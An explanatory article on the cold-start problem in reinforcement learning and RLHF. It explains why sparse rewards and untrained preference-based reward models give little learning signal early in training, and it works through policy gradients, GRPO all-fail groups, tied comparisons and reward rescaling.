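# The cold-start problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the auxiliary rewards used to overcome it

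## How a policy learns from rewards and from human judgements

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's judgements of the agent's behaviour, because for many tasks nobody can write down a formula for doing well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists uses in games, robotics, image generation and the training of large language models. In both kinds of training, a new agent acts more or less at random, so it seldom does anything worth rewarding. If all its poor attempts earn the same reward, it cannot learn which were better. This is the cold-start problem, and a common remedy is an auxiliary reward, meaning any reward that designers add to the main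 one to help the agent learn.

### An agent in a corridor

An agent starts in cell 0 of a corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10. At each step it moves one cell left or right, except that a move left from cell 0 leaves it where it is. It earns a reward of 1 for arriving in cell 10 and 0 for any other step. Each attempt ends after ten steps.

The cell the agent occupies is the *state*, its move is the *action*, and one attempt from start to finish is an *episode*. Researchers also call a sampled attempt a *rollout*. The corridor's reward is *sparse*, meaning it is zero almost everywhere. It is also an *outcome reward*, because it depends only on whether the agent completed the task.

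The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives the standard form, in which each further step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight down the corridor collects its reward of 1 on the tenth step, so its return from the start is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. From cell 9, one step from the end, the return is 1.

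The *policy* is the rule for choosing actions. In each state, it assigns a probability to each available action. In current systems it is usually a neural network whose adjustable numbers, the parameters θ, determine those probabilities. An untrained policy that goes left or right with equal probability reaches cell 10 only if it picks "right" ten times in a row, which happens in one episode in 1,024 on average. Training has to raise that success rate using only the returns of the episodes that the policy itself produces.

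### The policy gradient and its baseline

Policy-gradient methods adjust θ directly to raise the expected return, which is the sum, over all possible episodes, of each episode's return times its probability. Changing θ changes how likely each episode is but not its return. The gradient of the expected return is therefore the sum, over all episodes, of each episode's return times the gradient of its probability.

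Nobody can enumerate all the episodes of a realistic task, but the slope of a probability equals the probability itself times the slope of its logarithm. With that substitution the sum becomes an average over episodes, each weighted by how often the policy produces it, and a program can estimate such an average simply by running the policy. The logarithm has a further use. An episode's probability is a long product, partly the policy's choices and partly the environment's responses, and the logarithm splits it into a sum. The environment's terms do not depend on θ, so they drop out. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) stresses, the agent therefore needs no way of differentiating through the workings of its surroundings. What remains is an update for each step *t* of an episode:

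$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \,\big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The last factor is the direction in which the parameters must move to make action $a_t$ more probable in state $s_t$. $G_t$ is the return from that step on, α is a small step size, and $b$ is a *baseline*. When $b$ is zero, this is the REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. If a corridor rollout consists of ten moves to the right, REINFORCE makes each of those moves more probable.

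Subtracting a baseline speeds up learning by reducing the noise in the updates. Suppose the rewards changed so that every episode earned 100 in total, or 101 if it reached cell 10. Without a baseline, every update would push up the probability of whatever the agent had just done, sensible or not, by nearly the same amount. The better moves would still win in the long run, but only after very many episodes had averaged out the noise. Subtracting 100 leaves returns of 0 and 1, so only the episodes that reach cell 10 make their actions more likely.

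Subtracting the baseline changes the variance of the update but not its expected value, provided the baseline does not depend on the action. In Santana's short proof, the probabilities of all actions in a state sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their slopes sum to 0, and multiplying that sum by any such baseline adds 0 to the expected update. A usual choice of baseline is an estimate of the state's *value*, the expected return from that state under the current policy, which a second network learns alongside the policy.

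The return minus the baseline estimates the *advantage*, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as the expected return after taking a particular action in a state minus the expected return from that state overall. A positive advantage makes the action more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and an advantage of zero leaves the policy unchanged.

### Scoring answers against one another

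The same method trains language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or fragment of one), and a rollout is a complete answer. But learning the baseline is difficult at this scale. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a language model for mathematics, points out that the widely used algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) needs a value network about as large as the language model to do this. The value network must also be accurate at every token, even though the reward usually arrives only at the last one.

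The paper's alternative is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of *G* answers to the same question, scores each, and takes the group's own average as the baseline. The advantage of answer *i* with reward $r_i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage. Suppose that 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one of the 16 is correct, its advantage rises to about 3.87: dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare success more weight. If all 16 fail, every numerator is zero and the question gives the policy no direction at all.

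GRPO also keeps two restraints commonly used with PPO. It caps how much a single update can gain by changing an answer's probability, and it penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference model. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used groups of 16 to train the reasoning model R1-Zero, with simple rules that checked each answer for correctness and format.

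### Passing reward backwards

REINFORCE uses each rollout once and discards it, because its formula holds only for episodes that the current policy produced. Value-based methods get more out of each episode. They learn a number Q(s, a) for every state and action, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) defines as the expected discounted return after taking action *a* in state *s*. The agent then mostly picks the action with the highest number. The learning rule comes from the Bellman equation, in which an action's value under the best policy equals its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state. In the corridor (leaving the step limit aside), the agent's first arrival in cell 10 moves the value of "right" in cell 9 towards 1. Later updates give "right" a target of 0.9 in cell 8, 0.81 in cell 7, and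 so on back to the start.

Reusing stored experience speeds this up. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a network on seven video games from screen images and kept the million most recent frames in a *replay memory*. The program trained on random batches of 32 stored steps, so a single step could contribute to many updates. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) notes that replay especially helps with rare experiences, and credits the technique to a 1992 work by Lin. A value-based agent can thus learn much more than REINFORCE from one lucky walk to cell 10. But the backward passing has to start from a reward, and replay cannot supply one that the agent has never received.

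### Learning a reward from comparisons

So far the reward has come from a rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives scrambling an egg as a task for which it is unclear what the rule would be, even though a person can see whether a robot is doing it well. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the idea of learning from such judgements to two groups who independently proposed preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011, but later authors often cite the 2017 paper as the seminal reference for RLHF.

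In that paper a person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and marks which is better, or that they are equally good. The person can also declare them impossible to compare, and the pair then drops out of the data. A neural network, the *reward model*, predicts a reward for every step of each clip. Adding up the predictions gives totals $R_1$ and $R_2$, and the Bradley-Terry formula, a 1952 method for estimating scores from pairwise comparisons, turns the totals into a probability:

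$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If the totals are 1.2 for clip 1 and 0.7 for clip 2, their exponentials are 3.32 and 2.01. Dividing 3.32 by the sum, 5.33, gives 0.62, so the model predicts a 62% chance that the person prefers clip 1. The prediction depends only on the gap between the totals, so 6.2 and 5.7 would also give 62%, and comparisons therefore cannot determine the zero point of the learned reward. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread before giving them to the policy.

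Training minimises the *cross-entropy*. When the person chooses one clip, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that clip. It is 0.47 if the person picks clip 1 and 0.97 if they pick clip 2. The correction to the difference between the totals is also larger if they pick clip 2, because it is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the clip the person rejected. That probability is 0.38 if they pick clip 1 and 0.62 if they pick clip 2. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip and moves the totals closer together.

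Comparisons can guide the agent where an outcome reward gives no guidance. A person can prefer a clip of the agent walking from cell 3 to cell 5 over a clip of it going back and forth between cells 2 and 3, even though neither shows the end of the corridor. With enough such answers, the reward model learns to reward progress. Christiano and colleagues saw something like this in the driving game Enduro, where an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car. Their human raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the agent did better than one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the game's real score.

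Their system runs three processes at once:

1. The policy acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm updates it to maximise the predicted reward.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from those rollouts and sends them to a person. It favours pairs on which several separately trained reward models disagree, though in some tasks this did worse than picking at random.
3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to all the answers collected so far.

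As the policy's behaviour changes, people compare new clips, and their answers update the reward used to train the policy. With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched training on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. When the experimenters collected all comparisons at the start instead of throughout training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, for example, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to very long rallies.

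Human time is expensive, so researchers often substitute a *synthetic teacher*, a program that knows the task's true reward and picks whichever clip scored higher. The agent sees only the answers, and the experimenter can use the hidden reward to measure how well it learned. Real people are less consistent. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, includes synthetic teachers with particular faults. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, another puts more weight on the end of a clip, and a third skips pairs in which both clips are poor. Two leading algorithms that learned well from correct answers often did badly when the teacher could be wrong. Results with a perfect synthetic teacher therefore probably overstate how well a method would work with people, though human feedback sometimes works better. On one of the robotics tasks in the 2017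 study, it clearly beat synthetic feedback, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that stood upright.

### What a cold start is

*STEER* (2023), a paper on rewriting text in different styles, notes that researchers had studied cold starts mostly in recommender systems, which must guess a new user's tastes without any data. In work on language models, the term has also come to mean one of the remedies for the problem. *DeepSeek-R1* uses "cold-start data" for the worked examples that a model trains on before reinforcement learning begins, and *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) calls that preliminary stage a cold start.

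The cold-start problem occurs early in training, when the policy's behaviour is too poor for the reward to distinguish better from worse. This can happen in two different ways.

In one form of the cold-start problem, the policy never receives a reward. This happens to the corridor agent that never reaches cell 10 and to a language model that never samples a correct answer. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) explains that zero rewards yield zero gradients, so the parameters don't change. *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?* (Lin and Ie, 2026) uses a slightly wider definition, an initial probability of success *near* zero, which also covers policies that succeed too rarely to make progress in a reasonable time. R1-Zero did not have this difficulty. It started from a model that already scored 15.6% on a mathematics competition, so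 it presumably had correct answers to reinforce from early on.

In the other case, the agent receives a reward at every step, but the reward is unrelated to the task. An untrained reward model still gives each state a number, but that number reflects only the random initial weights of its network. If the model happens to rate cell 0 highest, the corridor agent will learn to keep moving left, away from the goal. *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning (2023)* reports that such uneven initial rewards contribute to wide variation in results across random seeds.

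Rescaling makes arbitrary rewards more dangerous because it hides how small the differences between them were. If an untrained model scores two answers 0.50 and 0.51, the GRPO formula turns the scores into advantages of −1 and +1, the same as it would give a wrong answer and a right one. A meaningless reward therefore changes the policy, possibly for the worse, whereas having no reward would leave it unchanged. Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari reward model on an initial batch of comparisons before the policy began learning, to reduce the risk that the agent would settle irreversibly into bad behaviour. But those comparisons had to use clips of a randomly initialised policy, and Lee and colleagues observe that a teacher can convey little by comparing such clips.

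## Why a policy that never succeeds learns nothing from a sparse reward

Policy-gradient methods learn from differences in reward. A policy that acts at random on a hard task fails almost every time, and under a sparse reward all failures score zero. A batch of attempts therefore usually contains no differences to learn from, and its update is exactly zero. The expected update over all possible batches is tiny.

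The expected update is tiny because only successes contribute to it. If a fraction *p* of episodes earn the reward, the average update cannot exceed *p* times the largest update a single success could cause. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) proves a version of this, showing that when the chance of any positive reward is below some small number ε, the policy gradient shrinks towards zero as ε does. A learned baseline does not help, because it leaves the expected update unchanged. A value network starts with arbitrary estimates, so even a return of zero can yield a non-zero advantage, but the resulting updates are noise and fade as the network learns to predict zero.

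### Twenty correct moves in a row

Lengthen the corridor to 21 cells and allow 20 steps, so that the agent has to move right 20 times in a row. If it goes left or right with equal probability, it succeeds once in 2²⁰ episodes, or 1,048,576. In 10,000 episodes its chance of even one success is

$$1 - \left(1 - 2^{-20}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.0095,$$

or about 1%. In the other 99% of cases, the policy ends the 10,000 episodes exactly as it began. The ten-step corridor would have produced about ten successes in the same number of episodes.

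Knowing the exact expected update would hardly help, because improving the policy in one cell adds little to the success rate until the policy has also improved in the other 19. For example, raising the probability of "right" from 0.5 to 0.6 in one cell lifts the success rate only from 0.95 to 1.14 in a million.

Success remains rare even after the policy first succeeds. Suppose the policy has one parameter θ for each cell and moves right with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), and REINFORCE uses a step size of 0.1. One success raises the probability of "right" from 0.5 to about 0.512 in all 20 cells. This increases the success rate by a factor of 1.64, but the next success still takes about 640,000 more episodes on average.

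*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves a bound on the gradient for a chain of *H* + 2 states with four actions in each. If the policy gives the correct action a probability below 1/4 in every state, then in a long enough chain the size of the exact gradient is at most (1/3)^(*H*/4). For *H* = 600 that is less than 10⁻⁷¹. In longer chains many of the higher derivatives are just as small, so methods that use curvature to escape flat regions provide little help either. A near-zero gradient can therefore mean either that the policy is close to the best possible or that it hardly ever visits the states where the reward is.

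The theorem applies only to policy-gradient methods. According to the same paper, algorithms designed for exploration can solve the chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with its length. Those algorithms are for problems with few enough states to list, such as a corridor, and camera images and text have too many.

The coin-flip calculation also assumes that the agent's choices in different cells are independent, which is usually not true of a neural network. A network that chooses "right" with probability 0.7 in every cell would reach the end about once in 1,250 episodes. *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL* (2018) describes networks that learn to predict the same action everywhere and then suddenly solve the whole chain. The paper favors a version in which the correct action varies at random from state to state, so that preferring one action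 everywhere doesn't help. The calculation therefore overstates how hard the plain corridor is for a network, though few real tasks have a solution as uniform as "always go right".

### Groups in which every attempt fails

With GRPO one can write out the update and watch it vanish. Suppose a group of answers to one question contains *c* correct answers, which earn 1, and *m* failed ones, which earn 0. The formula gives each correct answer an advantage of √(m/c) and each failed one −√(c/m). If the answers are equally long, and leaving aside GRPO's two restraints, the update is

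$$\frac{\sqrt{c\,m}}{c+m}\,\big(\bar v_{\text{correct}} - \bar v_{\text{failed}}\big)$$

where $\bar v_{\text{correct}}$ is the average of the directions that would make each correct answer more probable, and $\bar v_{\text{failed}}$ is the same for the failures. The policy moves towards its average success and away from its average failure. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, derive a bound on the gradient with the same factor in front, squared. The factor is 0.5 when half of the answers are correct and 0.24 when one in 16 is. When none is correct it is zero, and there is no average success to move towards.

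Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this an *all-fail group* in *When Every Rollout Fails*. Only the reward's part of the update is zero. The penalty for drifting from the reference model still applies, and other questions in the same batch still change the shared parameters.

The failures in such a group can differ. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) examines eight failed attempts at one programming problem. Four used up their 8,192-token allowance without running any code, and a fifth ran out after a single failed call. The other three ran code until they reached the eight-turn limit, but settled on a flawed algorithm. A programmer would probably rate those three higher. But the outcome reward is 0 for all eight, so GRPO computes no update, and rescaling the rewards cannot produce one. An auxiliary reward could give these failures different scores.

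If a policy has probability *p* of solving a question and its attempts are independent, all *K* attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) calculate in *I-SDPO* that this is 18.5% for *p* = 0.1 and *K* = 16. With the same group size, it falls to 2.8% at *p* = 0.2 and 0.33% at *p* = 0.3. The next table extends the calculation to harder questions and larger groups.

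| Chance of solving the question | All 16 attempts fail | All 64 fail | All 256 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.5% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 85.1% | 52.6% | 7.6% |
| 0.001 | 98.4% | 93.8% | 77.4% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An average success rate can understate how often every answer in a group fails. Suppose a policy solves half of its training questions 20% of the time and never solves the other half. Its average success rate is 10%, and 51% of its groups of 16 answers fail completely. If it solved every question 10% of the time, only 18.5% of groups would.

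More sampling helps in the middle rows of the table but not in the last. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the region where *p* is at or near zero the "dead zone". A language model that samples from its full range of tokens gives every possible answer some probability, so *p* is rarely exactly zero. But at *p* = 10⁻⁹ the first correct answer takes a billion attempts on average, which is more than any training run can make on one question.

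Modest extra sampling has helped little. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice*, trained two language models on mathematics with eight attempts per problem, and in one condition added eight more whenever the first eight had all failed. With the extra attempts, the smaller model's average score across six mathematics tests rose from 34.8% to 36.5%, while the larger model's fell from 44.0% to 41.7%. Eight more attempts would have helped a little on problems the models solve once in a hundred attempts, but not on problems they solve far less often.

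### Credit assignment and saturation

Researchers often discuss cold starts together with *credit assignment*, which means working out which of an agent's actions led to a reward. Credit assignment is only possible once the agent has received a reward. If the agent in the 21-cell corridor had 60 steps instead of 20, some attempts would reach the end after wandering back and forth. REINFORCE would then make every move in those attempts more probable, including the moves to the left. GRPO does much the same when it gives all the tokens of a correct answer the same advantage, including those in detours. With enough successes these errors average out, because helpful moves are more common in successful attempts than in failed ones, but a cold start provides no successes to average.

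In long tasks the two problems can be hard to separate. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses a transformer on tasks that require a chain of *L* steps and reward only the final answer. At first the model guesses the right answer about as often as chance would predict, so it receives some rewards, but a lucky guess carries almost no information about the steps before it. Once *L* passes a threshold, the initial gradient is exponentially small in *L*. Receiving some reward is therefore not always enough to end a cold start, because the reward also has to depend on behaviour that the policy could improve.

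GRPO's update also vanishes when every attempt succeeds, which is called *saturation*. *EchoRL* (2026) gives an example with four correct solutions to one problem. Their reasoning differs in quality, but all four earn a reward of 1, so GRPO cannot reinforce the best one more than the others. Saturation is a much smaller problem than a cold start, since the policy can already solve the problem it is given.

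The policy learns from questions that it answers correctly only some of the time. If it answers a question correctly with probability *p*, a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸, which *DRIFT* (2026) puts at 83.2% or more for any *p* between 0.2 and 0.8. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from such training, advises logging the share of groups with identical rewards from the first step. Counting all-success and all-failure groups separately is also useful, because a training run in which 40% of groups have identical rewards may be nearly finished or may have hardly started, depending on which kind they are.

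### A task on which four methods never earned a reward

Prakash and Buvanesh studied the extreme case directly. Their task uses a star-shaped graph, in which several branches run outwards from a central node. A language model reads a list of the graph's connections and must write out the path from the centre to a given end point. In the hard version there are ten branches of length ten. The experimenters used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that never found the right path, and deliberately gave it no worked solutions to imitate. They tried four methods:

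- Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.
- VinePPO, which splits an answer into steps. It samples several completions from just before and just after each step, and credits the step with the change in success rate.
- Progress Rewards, which does the same but samples the completions from a second model, the *prover*, and adds the result to the outcome reward.
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, which trains the model to get at least one of *N* answers right, in the hope that it will produce more varied answers.

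None of the four methods earned a reward at any point in training. This was expected of Dr. GRPO but is less obvious for the other three. VinePPO and Progress Rewards are meant to give feedback on every step, but they credit a step only if it changes the success rate. When all completions fail both before and after the step, that change is 0 − 0 = 0. These methods therefore depend on successes as much as GRPO does.

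The experimenters then gave Progress Rewards better provers, trained on easier graphs or on a mixture of easy and hard ones. The two provers solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. Between 50% and 60% of steps now had a non-zero advantage, but the model still failed every test and often filled its answers with repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the model being trained, since a step from which a capable prover can finish may not help a weaker model.

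Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning failed differently, because its formula puts a very large weight on wrong answers when failure is almost certain. On a medium-sized graph that plain Dr. GRPO can learn, the resulting updates pushed the model away from its own answers so hard that it, too, began repeating characters. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model stopped the repetition, but the model still did not learn the task. Pushing a policy away from its failures gives it little information about which answers would succeed.

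On a much easier version, with three branches of length three, the model succeeded about 20% of the time before training. All four methods learned this version, and VinePPO needed fewer updates than Dr. GRPO. This result makes it less likely that faulty code caused the failures, which was a concern because the experimenters had to implement several of the methods themselves. It also shows that better credit assignment helps once some attempts succeed.

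Changing the training data did help on the hard graphs. When half of the training problems were graphs with five branches of length five, Dr. GRPO learned to solve the hard ones with no change to the algorithm. Other easy graphs did not help. After training on graphs with only two branches, the model often checked two branches of a hard graph and then gave an answer. The model could solve graphs with branches of length two by looking up a single connection, and it did not learn to backtrack. In both cases the average training reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved only the easy half of the mixture. A mixture of all four kinds of graph also worked, so the experimenter does not have to guess the right difficulty in advance.

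The 65% prover helps explain this result. It had trained only on five-branch graphs, so most of its ability on the hard graphs had carried over from easier problems. The hard graphs in the mixture presumably contributed nothing to training until that transfer produced the first correct paths. The evidence comes from one artificial task and one small model, and Prakash and Buvanesh leave open whether the result extends to mathematics or programming.

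### Sparse rewards for harder and easier puzzles

*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast within one system, a model trained to generate short videos that solve puzzles. In the maze task, the video must trace a path from start to goal without crossing walls. In FlowFree, it must join pairs of coloured dots with paths that fill a grid and do not overlap. After training on videos of correct solutions, the model solved 66.1% of the mazes and 2.4% of the FlowFree puzzles. Reinforcement learning followed, with groups of 16 videos and a reward of 1 for a complete solution and 0 for anything else.

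| Success rate | Before reinforcement learning | Sparse reward, 1,000 steps | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 66.1% | 72.9% | 72.2% |
| FlowFree | 2.4% | 2.5% | 7.9% |

The last column comes from the paper's main training run, in which the model also earned credit for partial progress, such as keeping the dots in place or connecting cells of the same colour. Partial credit made no real difference in the mazes, where full solutions were common from the start. In FlowFree it roughly tripled the success rate, but the model still failed to solve more than nine puzzles in ten.

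Zhu and colleagues call the FlowFree result a cold-start problem because the model rarely finds a solution within a group. The 2.4% average success rate probably combines a few easy puzzles that the model solves often with many that it almost never solves. If every puzzle had a 2.4% chance of success, about 32% of groups of 16 would contain at least one solution, which should have allowed some learning.

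All-fail groups are also associated with weaker results in ordinary language-model training. *Train Less, Learn More*, by Zhang and colleagues, compared two variants of GRPO at a series of checkpoints. The share of problems on which every attempt failed had a correlation of −0.86 with each variant's test score relative to the better of the two. All-fail groups may not have caused the lower scores, since a weaker model will both fail more training problems and do worse on tests. But they do waste computation. In the paper's training runs with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, more than 35% of problems yielded no correct attempt. At a rate of 35%, a designer must sample about 1/(1 − 0.35), or 1.54, times as many problems to get the same number of useful groups.

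### Whether pretrained models escape the problem

Large language models do not start from random behaviour, because they have already trained on enormous amounts of text. That training can be enough for an outcome reward to work from the beginning, as it was for R1-Zero. But cold starts can still affect language models, as well as game-playing agents and robots.

The evidence does not support that conclusion for hard problems. Hou and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on 3,200 software-engineering tasks in which it had to edit code until a set of tests passed. The model was pretrained and had already had some supervised training in how to use the tools. Before reinforcement learning, it solved 99.4% of the 342 easy tasks, 0.5% of the 1,087 medium tasks and 0.2% of the 1,771 hard tasks, so its success rate was near zero on 89% of the training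 tasks. After GRPO, it solved 10.9% of the medium tasks and 6.4% of the hard ones, and 8.1% of the tasks it had failed at the start.

These gains show that a model can learn to solve a task even if every attempt in its initial group fails. They may come from rare successes, skills learned on other tasks, or both. Still, about 92% of the initially failed tasks remained unsolved. When a stronger model supplied short corrections partway through failed attempts, the share of initially failed tasks that the smaller model later solved by itself rose from 8.1% to 18.9%. The smaller model was therefore capable of learning at least some of the remaining tasks.

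Experiments in mathematics also support this. In the study by Tang and colleagues, ordinary GRPO reduced the number of completely failed problems for about 150 training steps, then made no further progress in the remaining 350. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave five models 256 attempts at each test problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered this score by an average of 0.5 percentage points. It often made the models more likely to succeed on a single attempt, but it did not increase the number of problems they could solve within 256 attempts. This is what one would expect if the models learned only from answers they could already produce.

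Pretraining also covers some subjects much better than others. *GANITLLM* (Roy Dipta, Mahbub and Najjar, 2026) trained Qwen3 models to solve mathematics problems and explain the reasoning in Bengali, a language that made up only 0.026% of one earlier model's training text. When the problems were presented in random order, all eight attempts in some groups failed, so the advantages fell to zero. Yet the 4-billion-parameter starting model already answered 69% of the questions in a standard Bengali mathematics test correctly, mostly by reasoning in English. A model with a good average score can therefore still have a cold start, depending on the problem and on what counts as success.

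## Why a reward learned from preferences says little at first

A reward model scores every step of every attempt, which could help when rewards are sparse. But early in training the scores are mostly arbitrary, and correcting them requires people to compare clips of the policy's own poor behaviour.

A policy that acts at random produces clips that look much alike, so a person has little reason to prefer one to another. With few real preferences to fit, the reward model stays close to its arbitrary initial outputs. The policy then learns whatever behaviour those outputs happen to reward, and that behaviour supplies the next clips. In the corridor, one clip might show the agent stepping between cells 0 and 1 and another between cells 1 and 2, which a person would probably call a tie. If the untrained reward model happens to give cell 1 the highest reward, the agent learns to stay near cell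 1, and the next two clips will be even harder to tell apart.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) attributes this lack of variety to random exploration, which may cover little of the environment. The problem is worse in some tasks than in others. A teacher can rank two random attempts to make a simulated robot run, because the robot usually moves farther in one of them. But if a game requires a long series of correct moves to earn the first points, two random attempts usually both score zero. Christiano and colleagues expected some lack of variety even in robotics. They took a quarter of their robotics comparisons from a randomly initialised policy, and in the instructions for a pendulum-balancing task they warned contractors to expect many ties in which the pendulum had already fallen.

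### The arithmetic of ties

Suppose one clip in 1,000 contains anything of value, and a teacher comparing two clips declares a tie unless exactly one of them does. The chance that a random pair does not end in a tie is 2 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.2%. Christiano and colleagues collected 700 labels for each robotics task. On average, 1.4 of those labels would be informative, and there is a 25% chance that none would be.

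| Clips containing something of value | Pairs that differ | Informative labels expected in 700 | Chance of no informative label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 18% | 126 | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.0% | 14 | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 1.4 | 25% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.02% | 0.14 | 87% |

Ibarz and colleagues assume a rate of 750 labels an hour. If the two clips in each comparison were equally likely to be preferred, an hour of labeling would yield 750 bits of information. If only one clip in 1,000 is valuable, the answer is almost always "tie", and the same hour yields about 17 bits. Even an informative label doesn't show which part of the preferred clip was better. An Atari clip has 25 steps, and the reward model could credit any of them.

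Longer clips reduce the number of ties. If each step has an independent 1% chance of earning a reward, two single steps differ in reward only 2% of the time. A 25-step clip has a 22% chance of containing at least one reward, so in about 35% of pairs exactly one clip contains a reward. Christiano and colleagues say that ties never made up a large majority of their data because they compared clips. They also found that the model learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame.

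### What a tied label teaches

Write *d* for the difference between the model's totals for the two clips, and σ(*d*) for the resulting probability that the person prefers clip 1. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, so its loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln \sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

and the slope of this loss with respect to *d* is σ(*d*) − ½. If an untrained model gives two clips totals that differ by 0.01, then σ(*d*) is 0.5025 and the slope is 0.0025. A clear preference between the same two clips would give a slope of about 0.5, or 200 times as much. Ties therefore barely change a model that already rates everything about equally, and what little they do change makes its ratings more equal still.

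The loss on a tied label can never fall below ln 2, or about 0.693, so games with sparse rewards have a high minimum loss, as Ibarz and colleagues note. If 99.8% of labels are ties, a model that predicts 50% for every pair has an average loss of 0.6931, while a perfect model has one of 0.6918. An experimenter could hardly tell them apart by their loss. A reward model can also be useful despite a high loss. In Enduro, the loss was more than four times its minimum because the synthetic teacher ranked nearly identical clips on differences of a single point. The model ignored those differences but learned that crashes were bad, and the agent played well.

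Christiano and colleagues held that ties still provide significant information as long as they are not too common. This is plausible, because a tie corrects a model strongly when the model wrongly predicts a large difference. If the predicted totals differ by 2, the slope of the loss is 0.38, so ties can remove false peaks from the learned reward. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) tested this with 100 simulated reward functions. Using "about equal" answers instead of discarding them improved learning in three of four tasks and made very little difference in the fourth. But those experiments also included real preferences. In a cold start almost every label is a tie, and a model fitted only to ties can learn only that everything it has seen is equally good.

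Forcing people to choose does not solve the problem. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) assumes that people who cannot declare a tie pick at random, and argues that the learned reward then misjudges how strong their preferences are. The random choices would roughly cancel out over many labels, but when there are few, each one pushes the model in an arbitrary direction about 200 times as hard as the tie in the example above. The Bradley-Terry formula has no third outcome, which *Multi-Type Preference Learning* (2024) calls a significant limitation. The half-vote works around it.

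### Rescaling and the initial reward

Rescaling the rewards can undo what the model has learned from ties. Reinforcement learning with neural networks is very sensitive to the size of the rewards, so experimenters often rescale them to a fixed standard deviation. Christiano and colleagues used 1 in robotics and 0.05 in Atari. Ibarz and colleagues also used 0.05, and repeated the rescaling every 100,000 steps.

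Suppose an untrained reward model's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.001. Rescaling them to a standard deviation of 0.05 multiplies them by 50, and rescaling to 1 multiplies them by 1,000. If training on a few hundred ties then shrinks the standard deviation to 0.0001, the next rescaling to 0.05 multiplies the outputs by 500. The policy's rewards therefore vary as much as before, even though the labels rated neither clip in each pair as better.

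Rescaling amplifies the noise much less once the model has learned even one real difference between states. Suppose it learns to give a reward of 1 to one state in 1,000, while the rewards for the rest still vary by 0.001. The overall standard deviation is then about 0.032, so rescaling it to 0.05 multiplies the rewards by only 1.6, and the noise ends up about 30 times smaller than it would have been. The first few informative labels can therefore have a large effect.

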